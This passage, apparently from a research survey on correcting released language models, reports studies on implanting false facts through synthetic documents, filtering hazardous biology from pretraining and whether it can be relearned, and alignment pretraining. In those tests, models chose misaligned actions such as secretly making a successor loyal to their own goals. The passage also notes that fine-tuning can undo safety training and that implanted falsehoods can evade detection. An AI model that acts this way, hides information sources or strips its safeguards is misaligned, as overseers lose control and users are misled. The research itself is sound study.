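SDF also worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones, across several families from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before any training, when the researchers gave it the true and false answers as options. On most measures, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts.

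### From false facts to true corrections

False facts are useful for this research because a model can't have learned them already, so if it gives the implanted answer, the method must have put it there. With true facts, some right answers might come from better recall of facts learned earlier, as may have happened in the SQuAD test.

Most real corrections are closer to plausible than to egregious. Companies often change chief executives, so the news about Okoro resembles the invented post-cutoff events that SDF implants well. A true fact also agrees with the rest of the world, so its documents need fewer invented details to be consistent. These are reasons to expect SDF to do at least as well with true corrections as it did with plausible false facts.

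A true fact can still look implausible to a model. If nearly every page on the subject in its pretraining data repeats a mistake, the correction may be as hard to implant as a claim about cakes. The holder can easily check this beforehand with the probability test, by offering the model the old and new answers as options. If the model assigns almost no probability to the new answer, the holder can plan for more documents.

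Slocum and colleagues measured whether models used the new fact where it was relevant, and how often they mentioned it where it wasn't. They didn't test whether models could distinguish who ran a company in 2023 from who runs it now, which a holder needs to know. A model that has learned Okoro's name from thousands of documents could easily give it in answer to both questions.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

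SDF takes a separate training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the same effect with one run. They put a false fact in a marked field of the system prompt, followed it with a document written as if the fact were true, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document. They trained on up to 10,000 facts, then tested the model on new ones. If the method works, a holder could change what the model treats as true by editing one line of the prompt.

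An answer counted as a success only if it followed the fact and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. For rough estimates and questions about consequences, the results were close to SDF's, except for facts dated after the cutoff. The model tended to attribute those facts to the prompt because it had no other knowledge of the events.

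Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for following the fact without mentioning where it came from. They warn that this may teach the model to hide the source without changing how much it believes the fact.

The trained models often gave up the false fact when challenged. After the model stated the fact, the user asked whether it was sure, then claimed to have found the opposite in authoritative references. The model still asserted the fact after both objections in 47% of conversations after training and 55% with reinforcement learning added, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained by SDF on the individual fact kept asserting it more often.

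The study doesn't test why the model gives way, but doubt inside the model explains at most part of it. The researchers translated the model's intermediate states into words and counted those such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common at the end of the marked field in the original model when the fact was false. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, yet it still gave way in about half of the conversations. The model gave way more often on facts that produced more of these words, but only after reinforcement learning.

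SDF may help a model defend a claim because it changes the weights behind that particular fact, which makes the old answer harder to recover. Training a model to follow its prompt leaves the old answer in place, and an objection from the user can bring it back. The large amount of supporting detail in SDF documents is a less likely explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' prompted model also had details to use in the Kansas debate and still gave way.

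The method may be less suited to larger models. After training, Qwen3.6-27B followed the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

### A side effect of one false fact

Sutradhar and Roger also found that SDF can make a model more likely to rate invented things as real. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, including some invented for the test, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real. After SDF on a single false fact, the average was 34.3%, compared with 11.6% for the model trained to follow its prompt. Both kinds of model still classed real things as real, and their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

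This is a large effect from one implanted fact, and it matters for anyone who wants a model to answer "I don't know" when it should. A model that readily treats orrenite as a mineral may also make up its properties. Training on true documents might do less harm, since they describe things that exist, but this study didn't test that. A holder of the weights can run the same check with a few dozen invented names before and after training.

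### Consequences for each remedy

Editing works best when people will ask for the corrected fact directly. A holder who edits the name of a chief executive should first write down the questions whose answers depend on that name, then test them all after the edit. If the model answers some incorrectly, the holder can add those answers to the edits, but no list will cover every task in which the fact might matter.

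Documents for further training should use the fact as well as state it. A set about Harwood Foods could include an interview with Okoro about his student years, an article on the tea market and a timeline with the dates of Berg's time in charge. The timeline would help the model keep giving the right answer for 2023.

Retrieval handles dependent answers well if the search finds the relevant pages. To answer the question about Brightwell tea, the system may need one page on who makes it and another on who runs that company. The model may back down if a user objects, but the user can still read the page. Sutradhar and Roger counted citing the source as a failure, but most people want an assistant that uses documents to do this. Their method, which they present as a research tool, is therefore not a ready-made improvement to retrieval.

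A deeply learned correction may be harder to replace when the fact changes again. If Okoro leaves in 2028, a model trained to keep asserting his appointment when challenged may also keep naming him after retrieving a page about his successor. Slocum and colleagues challenged models' false beliefs with arguments, not newer documents, so it is uncertain how serious this problem would be. The risk is still a reason to keep facts that change often in a document collection rather than in the weights.

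### The same method can implant a falsehood

SDF does not depend on the claim being true. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had almost no effect on belief in plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could recognise such documents as untrustworthy, but they still learned the claims from them.

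Someone could therefore download a model, give it a false account of a vote or a medicine, and publish the result as an ordinary variant. The change can be small, too. A rank-1 LoRA implanted the false facts well after ten passes through the documents. (False documents have also been proposed as a safeguard against dangerous knowledge, with poor results that the next section covers.)

A user has some ways to detect an implanted fact. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the fact, probably because the training documents had described it as surprising. A careful writer could avoid that. Someone who also has the original weights can run both versions on ordinary web text and compare their internal states. After basic SDF, the difference revealed the subject of the implanted fact even when the text was about something else. Mixing more ordinary text into the training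 made this trace fainter. The falsehoods hardest to detect with truth probes were plausible ones about recent events.

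## Can knowledge filtered out before training be put back?

Synthetic documents can make a model adopt a single claim that its pretraining data never contained, but restoring a whole subject takes much more work. If a developer's filters removed nearly every page about a branch of medicine, someone who wants to restore the subject to the released model has to supply thousands of connected facts, along with the vocabulary and background those pages would have taught. To test whether the original data limits what can be restored, researchers deliberately withhold a subject from pretraining and then try to teach it to the model.

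### Why researchers have to train models for the test

It would be cheaper to take a released model that is weak on a subject, train it on that subject and see whether it catches up with a stronger one. But released models differ in size, architecture, amount of training and much else, so a low score doesn't show that a model's data was filtered. On the hazardous-biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% and the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4%. A model they trained without removing any biology scored only 43.2%. These scores alone might suggest that its data had been filtered, but the likelier reason is that it had trained on far less text.

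A fair comparison requires training models from scratch, in the same way and for the same length of time, on data that differ only in whether they include the subject. This is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues paid for their training runs through a $476,000 computing contract, and their models are small by current standards.

### Models without hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, less than a tenth of the amount used to train Olmo 3. Most of the data was web text, and the last 50 billion tokens were used in a midtraining stage with more scientific and instructional material.

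The filter has two stages. A keyword search flags documents that contain several specialist terms, and a small classifier then checks whether each flagged document concerns hazardous biology. The stronger version skips the classifier and removes everything the search flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weaker version uses the same pretraining filter but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removes 4.96% of documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents more than once, so that all models had the same number of training tokens.

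The test asks for specialist knowledge that relates to biological threats but is fairly harmless in itself. Many of its multiple-choice questions were too easy to guess. Always picking the longest option would have scored 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also ran a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on which one it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

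| | Unfiltered | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They might have done badly because the filter had also removed practice with this kind of question, so O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other topics. Both gained about two points, so the gap barely changed.

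They report no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The table mostly supports this, though the model trained with the stronger filter scored 1.7 points lower on the exam questions. The weaker filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on one test, predicting the last word of a passage. A biology filter can hardly explain that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models probably mean little.

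### Training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on research papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 weight updates and 305 million tokens. This did not restore the knowledge to the unfiltered model's level, whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA. When developers instead try to suppress the same knowledge after training, a few hundred updates or fewer are usually enough to bring it back.

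This supports the view that the original data determines the limit, but the amount of training was modest, equal to about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues say that this isn't very large in absolute terms. The experiment also covers only one subject and one model size, and it measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions. None of the models had the usual training as an assistant.

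The second result is about reading. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard to answer from general knowledge but easy with the abstract in view. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had evidently learned enough English and ordinary science from the rest of their data to follow a technical passage on a subject they had hardly met. For the people who want filtering as a safeguard this is a weakness, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other protections. (They add that anyone who can search for such a passage could also read it without the model's help.)

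### Absent and suppressed knowledge

A developer can also train on unfiltered data and then try to stop the model from using the hazardous part. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which uses LoRA to fine-tune the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal state but ordinary text doesn't. The two methods performed similarly under ordinary questioning, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the options were hidden. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also impaired the model's use of hazardous passages in the prompt.

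The two kinds of model differed once they were trained on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The models with suppressed knowledge quickly recovered it, although the articles didn't teach it, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Many researchers think that training after pretraining tends to add a thin layer over abilities that remain underneath, an idea that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a "wrapper". Any later training can disturb that layer, but the filtered models had little knowledge under it to recover.

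Someone who has the weights can roughly test whether a model already knows about a harmless subject by training it a little on unrelated or loosely related text. If its answers on the subject improve, the model probably had the knowledge already.

Experiments with harmless skills show the same contrast. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on records of chess games. Some models got no training signal from replies to check, while others learned to reply and then had the skill removed by various methods. When both groups were then trained on replies to check, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the others. For subject–verb agreement in English, the difference was much smaller and sometimes reversed, partly because the removal methods hadn't fully removed the skill.

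*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the speed of relearning depends on how a network's weights happen to be arranged, as well as on what information is missing. The arrangement of the weights could therefore explain part of the gap in *Deep Ignorance*.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to make the filtered models even more resistant by adding false documents. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with complete nonsense, and added the results to the midtraining data. Multiple-choice questions showed the models learning the real subject slightly more slowly, but the false documents often raised their scores on the other measures. The false papers can't have taught the models true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they made the models familiar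 enough with the language of biology to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced no coherent false account for a model to adopt. This fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that synthetic documents work best when they agree with one another.

### Teaching a harmless subject back

Since *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025, several groups have filtered a harmless subject out of a model's training data and then taught the model that subject. Their results differ by a factor of hundreds, largely because they measured different things.

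Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. They then trained it on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of English Wikipedia. This took 85 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned biology and then gone through unlearning, a kind of training meant to erase a subject.

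In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model then needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about 75,000 words, the length of a short book, which can cover only a small part of medicine. The filtered model probably caught up by learning how research papers are phrased, since it trained on them just before the test, while the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and had no special practice with papers. Training on Wikipedia's biology articles gave no similar advantage, because the unfiltered model in that experiment had already trained on them.

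This is another reason for a holder to test a retrained model with questions and not rely on the training loss.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also removed medical content from the training data, for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They again measured how well the models predicted medical text. Marosi and Antal report that the filtered models needed less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens to recover, and that larger models needed a smaller share.

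The most informative test for someone who holds the weights may be one that used the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the Rust documents from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. They then gave the model 212 programming tasks and checked how many of its programs compiled. Imitating a style isn't enough to produce a program that compiles.

| | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
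|---|---|---|
| Before the Rust documents came back | 18% | 45% |
| After more training on the full data | 37% | 41% |

The extra training added 13% to the model's original number of tokens, far more than in *Deep Ignorance*. But it used the ordinary mixture of web text. If Rust made up about 0.22% of that text, as in the labelled data, the Rust documents amounted to only about 0.03% of the original training tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, knowledge of hazardous biology did not return even when the relevant text amounted to about twice that share.

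The filter left in other programming languages, which have much in common with Rust. A model that can write C++ has already learned what loops and functions are for. The biology test, however, requires particular findings from particular papers, which general knowledge of biology doesn't supply. The 3% of Rust documents that remained may also have helped. In chess, models that had kept 3% of the training signal for replies to check needed only a quarter as much later training as models that had kept none.

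### What the rest of the data supplies

Marosi and Antal show that a model can work out much of a skill from text that never teaches it directly. They trained chess models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks still gave too much probability to illegal moves, but a short period of further training corrected most of that.

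A model that has learned more in general can also need less text to learn missing facts. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on ordinary web text, but not to predict a capital city soon after the name of its country. Marosi and Antal then restored that part of the training at several points. From the last three points, one copy needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that a new model would need to reach the same level. From the three earlier points, it did not reach that level in the time allowed.

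They also tried teaching false capitals by shuffling the names among the countries. Starting from the last point, this took 12 times as many tokens as teaching the true ones, although the two were almost equally hard to teach a new model. The true capitals must therefore have needed fewer tokens mostly because the model had already picked up something about which city goes with which country. The rest of the web contains no such traces of an employer's mileage rate. Shuffled capitals are an imperfect stand-in for it, because they contradict what the model has partly learned. Even so, a wholly private fact should be harder to teach than a public one that a filter removed.

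None of the models in these experiments had more than 7 billion parameters, so extrapolating to a model like Gemma 4 31B is risky. Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Their largest model, trained with the most precise filter, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. But larger models also needed less further training to catch up, relative to their original training. Marosi and Antal found both trends too. They explain that as models improve in general, unfiltered ones learn more from text on the subject, while filtered ones become better prepared to learn it later.

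### Useful knowledge that the filter also removes

A filter that catches nearly every document on a subject usually catches many on other subjects too. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* found 98% of the documents it was meant to find, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in a set of scientific papers were about the target subject. When the test set included web pages, that share fell to 44%.

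The share of mistakes may have been larger in the real training data. O'Brien and colleagues also made a much looser filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated some part of it as more likely hazardous than not. This filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the stronger one. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of the documents that the stronger filter removed as probably hazardous. The collection had about 410 million documents, so the stronger filter removed some 30 million that the classifier did not rate as probably hazardous. The looser filter would also have let more hazardous text through, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much.

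General tests may not detect such a loss of knowledge, because they average over many subjects and include few questions about the neighbouring ones. Glarou and Jaggi tested subjects separately and found that, when they filtered out medicine, their largest model's loss on the right answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and 0.03 for other subjects.

Rathi and Radford reduce the damage to related knowledge by filtering words and phrases instead of whole documents. If an article on growing vegetables indoors mentions food poisoning, their method hides the medical phrase and trains on the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with document filtering. The same approach could preserve related knowledge in other subjects, but it needs a classifier that labels every token.

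Quality filters raise a similar problem. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that large enough models are little harmed by "junk" text and can learn useful information from it. If the same is true of the models people download, some developers are discarding facts for little benefit.

Marosi and Antal give a formula for how well a model does when only some of the examples of a fact are left. It uses odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If training keeps a fraction *f* of the examples,

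odds(*f*) = *f* · odds(all) + (1 − *f*) · odds(none)

where odds(all) and odds(none) belong to models that learned from all of the examples and from none, and that predict other text equally well. Suppose that the model with all the examples gives the right capital with a probability of 50%, which is odds of 1, and the model with none gives it with 5%, or odds of about 0.053. Keeping 30% of the examples gives odds of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.053 ≈ 0.34, or a probability of about 25%. When they tested a version of the formula on capitals in 7-billion-parameter models, its errors were less than half the difference between two training runs that should have been alike. It was less accurate for most of the other skills they tried.

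### The same resistance for every holder

The resistance to misuse that O'Brien and colleagues want would affect anyone training the model, whatever their intentions. A public-health laboratory that needs help with ordinary virology would have to fill the same gap in the model's knowledge as someone planning harm. So would a user whose subject was removed only because a keyword search was too broad.

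Developers may make such gaps harder to fill. Glarou and Jaggi propose a method that filters out medical text and, once every 50 training steps, also trains the model against predicting it. This raised the amount of later training needed by a factor of 20, to about 2 million tokens. If the classifier wrongly labels a harmless document as medical, the method can train the model against that document's contents as well as leaving it out.

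Obtaining text on the missing subject may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues cite over $200,000 for preparing the research collections and tests on hazardous subjects they used. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of Rust can download plenty of Rust code, but little text may be available for a language with few speakers. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work by Longpre and colleagues (2025) in which performance in such languages improved more from pretraining on them alongside other languages than from training added later.

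The order of training can hinder learning even when there is enough text. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models can fail to learn material introduced late, despite having the capacity for it, when a little of the training still rewards them for keeping what they learned earlier. Replay, which mixes earlier or general text into the new training, still seems worthwhile when the missing knowledge is harmless. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), small models learned code and mathematics better from a mixture of specialised and general text than from specialised text alone. Someone who holds the weights may have to try several proportions of the two.

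None of the experiments with harmless subjects used the thousands of rewrites per document that worked well on 200 short Wikipedia passages. Rewriting might reduce the amount of original text that a holder of the weights needs, but a whole subject is far larger than those passages. Until someone tests rewriting on a whole subject, retrieval is the safer choice for a harmless subject that a filter has removed.

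## Can a released model's dispositions and slants be corrected?

Retrieval can supply facts that a model lacks, but putting a paracetamol leaflet in the prompt may not stop the model from refusing to discuss doses. Such refusal is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way across many questions. Other examples are a habit of praising one political party and a habit of choosing harmful actions when the prompt offers a choice.

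Testers need many questions to measure a disposition, because it is a matter of how often the model behaves a certain way, while a single question can reveal a missing fact. If a model refuses 30 of 100 harmless medical questions before a correction and 10 of 100 new ones afterwards, the correction has partly worked. To measure a political slant, a tester can use the same wording to ask about the failures of two governments and compare the answers.

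There is now evidence that pretraining helps shape a model's dispositions and slants. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, they are a surface style that a few examples can change.

### Training on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training data describe AI. Web text contains science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A model that learns from this text how an AI behaves might behave the same way when told in its prompt that it is an AI.

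Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model had ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed text about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more had the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI systems act well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

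The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the people responsible for the system intend.

On the 2,671 scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action in 45% of cases, the one trained on filtered data in 31%, and the one trained with documents about well-behaved AI in 9%. On the other 1,503 scenarios, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, so the documents had taught more than the answers to particular scenarios. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the covered scenarios and left it at 40% on the rest.

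The 45% is hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders. The model with ordinary data had the strongest bias of this kind, so it may have had little disposition either way. In that case, the added documents gave the model a good tendency where it had none, which is probably easier than replacing a bad one.

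### Changing only the end of base training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents late, in midtraining alone or in an extra billion tokens of training on the finished base model. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the covered scenarios. The last column shows the results when the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

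| Training data | Base model | After post-training, plain prompt | After post-training, "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good AI added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good AI added in an extra billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
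| Bad AI added in an extra billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Changing only midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, gave about four fifths of the benefit of adding documents throughout when the model had the "harmless" prompt, but only about half when it had the plain prompt.

The extra billion tokens of training will matter more to someone who holds a released base model, because that training starts from the finished model. Redoing midtraining would require training on 50 billion tokens from the checkpoint just before it, which few developers publish. Half of the text in the shorter treatment was synthetic and half was replayed midtraining data. After post-training, it did about as well as adding ten times as many documents throughout training.

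It is also cheap. A complete run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which Tice and colleagues price at $1.75 each. Scaled by token count, training on 50 billion tokens would cost about $3,200 and on one billion about $63. For a model the size of Gemma 4 31B, it would cost roughly $14,000 and $280. Writing 500 million tokens of documents would cost about $2,000 at the price Slocum and colleagues paid, more than the one-billion-token training run, but Tice and colleagues have published their documents.

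This is still more than a thousand times as much text as a small fine-tune like LIMA's, which used about 750,000 tokens. The holder also has to turn the corrected base model into an assistant, and Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for that post-training. Adding a chat vector might avoid that step, though they didn't test it.

There are reasons not to expect the same gain elsewhere. The post-training examples on safety mostly concerned people misusing a model, for instance to produce toxic text, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that it explains why their best-behaved models got slightly worse in post-training. It also means that the 34% left after ordinary post-training is a weak baseline, since examples aimed at the tested behaviour might have lowered it. Olmo 2 7B, an ordinary released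 assistant, scored 7.7% with the same "harmless" prompt. (It had much more training of other kinds, so the comparison is loose.)

The test only requires the model to choose between two lettered options, and a model that picks the honest one might act differently over a long task with tools. Models this small can't do such tasks well enough for anyone to check. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven general tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%, although some of that drop may be chance because each version was trained only once.

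Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than documents that directly describe what an AI did in a difficult situation and why. A holder who wants to change a disposition should probably write documents about the situations in which it matters.

### Do models spring back?

If pretraining shapes dispositions, a later correction might not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

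They treat a language model as a compression program. A program that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, because a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of one half, the word takes 1 bit, and at about one in a thousand it takes 10. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training text better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so where two collections of text conflict, it compresses the whole best by favouring the larger one.

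With some assumptions about how the data are distributed, Ji and colleagues derive what happens when a little new training disturbs the model:

|*D*₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| · Δ₂

|*D*₁| and |*D*₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets, and each Δ is how far the model's predictions move away from that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large, the disturbance moves the model 1,000 times as far from its post-training behaviour as from its pretraining behaviour.

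The derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, so the order of training has no effect, but in practice the effect is large. The base models of Tice and colleagues changed more after 500 million tokens of documents at the end of training than after 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout training.

Ji and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the formula. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first, but lost their good behaviour faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, as expected if the models were approaching their pretraining behaviour. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and was stronger in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

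A second experiment compared versions of a model saved at different points in fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that a model returns to its earlier behavior more easily than it moves away from it. But the two directions of training used different answers, and the earlier version's may have been easier to predict. Some of the differences in loss were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

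The experiments show that a few hundred opposing examples can undo a correction made with thousands, so anyone who obtains a published model can easily reverse its correction. Tice and colleagues found that unrelated training didn't have the same effect. They trained their assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels.

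### When filtering makes a correction harder

Toxic language is an older example of a disposition that is hard to remove. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further pretraining made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still bring it out. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering toxic text out before pretraining can make a model's toxicity harder to remove afterwards.

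Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove, until 4chan's share of the data reached about 10%.

Steering, which changes the model's internal state while it writes, benefited most. The researchers find a direction in that state that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the state the other way. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for another feature, the push changes that feature too. The same kind of side effect undermines edits to single facts. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature overlapped less with the others as it became more common in the data. A model trained on very little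 toxic text may therefore have no direction for toxicity that someone holding the weights could push against without changing other features.

The table gives toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the correction harmed the model.

| Correction | Clean data, toxicity | Clean data, loss | 10% 4chan, toxicity | 10% 4chan, loss |
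|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Weak steering of the 4chan model offers the best trade-off. Strong steering almost eliminates toxicity, but it roughly halves the probability that the model gives to a typical correct token (e^(2.62 − 3.23) ≈ 0.54). When models were fine-tuned on example answers, the most common method, the 4chan text made hardly any difference. Someone who holds the weights and does nothing, or only fine-tunes in this way, therefore gains little or nothing from a developer's decision to leave toxic text in the training data.

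These were small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, so the 10% can't be assumed to hold for larger ones. The bottom rows of the earlier table partly support the general idea. Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining left a model less misaligned after post-training than ordinary data did. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may have targeted the behaviour more easily because the model had already learned it. When they added such documents only at the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse, so any benefit seems to depend on early exposure.

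None of this is a reason to keep hazardous knowledge in the training data. A model has to represent abuse to avoid it, but it can refuse to help make a pathogen without knowing how to make one.

### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

The best-known political correction of a released model is R1 1776, a retrained version of the open-weight Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The American search company Perplexity published it in February 2025. On subjects that China censors, the original model tended to answer with official party messaging, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. eWeek reports that in other cases the model refused to answer, and that Perplexity said it couldn't use the model's reasoning without first dealing with the censorship.

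*R1 1776*, an entry in the AI product directory There's AI For That, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained the model on answers that included the reasoning behind them. That is about 130 prompts per topic, a modest amount for a model of this size.

Perplexity claims in its documentation that R1 1776 is "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reasons as well as it did before the additional training. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and other language models to judge how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Since Perplexity chose the topics, trained the model and designed the test, someone else needs to check the results.

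Even a perfect score on this test would support only part of the claim, because the test measures evasion, and a model can answer every question directly while giving only one side. Checking accuracy requires comparing the answers with reliable sources, and checking for bias requires matched questions, for example about censorship in China and in other countries. A tester should also include sensitive subjects outside the 300 topics. If the model still evades those, the training changed its answers on particular subjects but not its general tendency to evade.

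The case also gives little evidence of where the slant came from. DeepSeek may have added it in post-training, in which case it should be easier to undo, or the pretraining text may have been one-sided. DeepSeek describes the pretraining data for R1's base model only as web pages and e-books, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Someone with the weights could get some evidence by checking how the base model continues a neutral encyclopedia article on a censored event.

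Anyone who trains a model to stop refusing some questions should also check that it still refuses the ones it should, because mathematics and reasoning scores don't measure that.

### Safety after harmless training

Training that has nothing to do with refusals can still weaken them. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues found stability after training on Python exercises, but they measured which action a model chooses for itself, not whether it refuses a user, so the findings don't conflict.

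Filtering the pretraining data may not prevent the loss. Li, Tang and colleagues built a world of invented drugs and effects, in which a model should answer ordinary medical questions but refuse to help anyone cause harm. They removed every example of harmful help from a small model's pretraining data, then taught the model to refuse. After harmless fine-tuning, it still complied with 43.2% of harmful requests, because it could work out the answers from harmless statements about side effects. Removing all mention of bad effects brought compliance close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

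Li, Tang and colleagues propose inserting a short label after every passage of pretraining text, marking it safe or unsafe, and having the model write the same labels as it answers. With this method, compliance after harmless fine-tuning was 2.2%, and accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%. A developer can do this before release, but they don't show that someone with the released weights could get the same result by adding labels afterwards.

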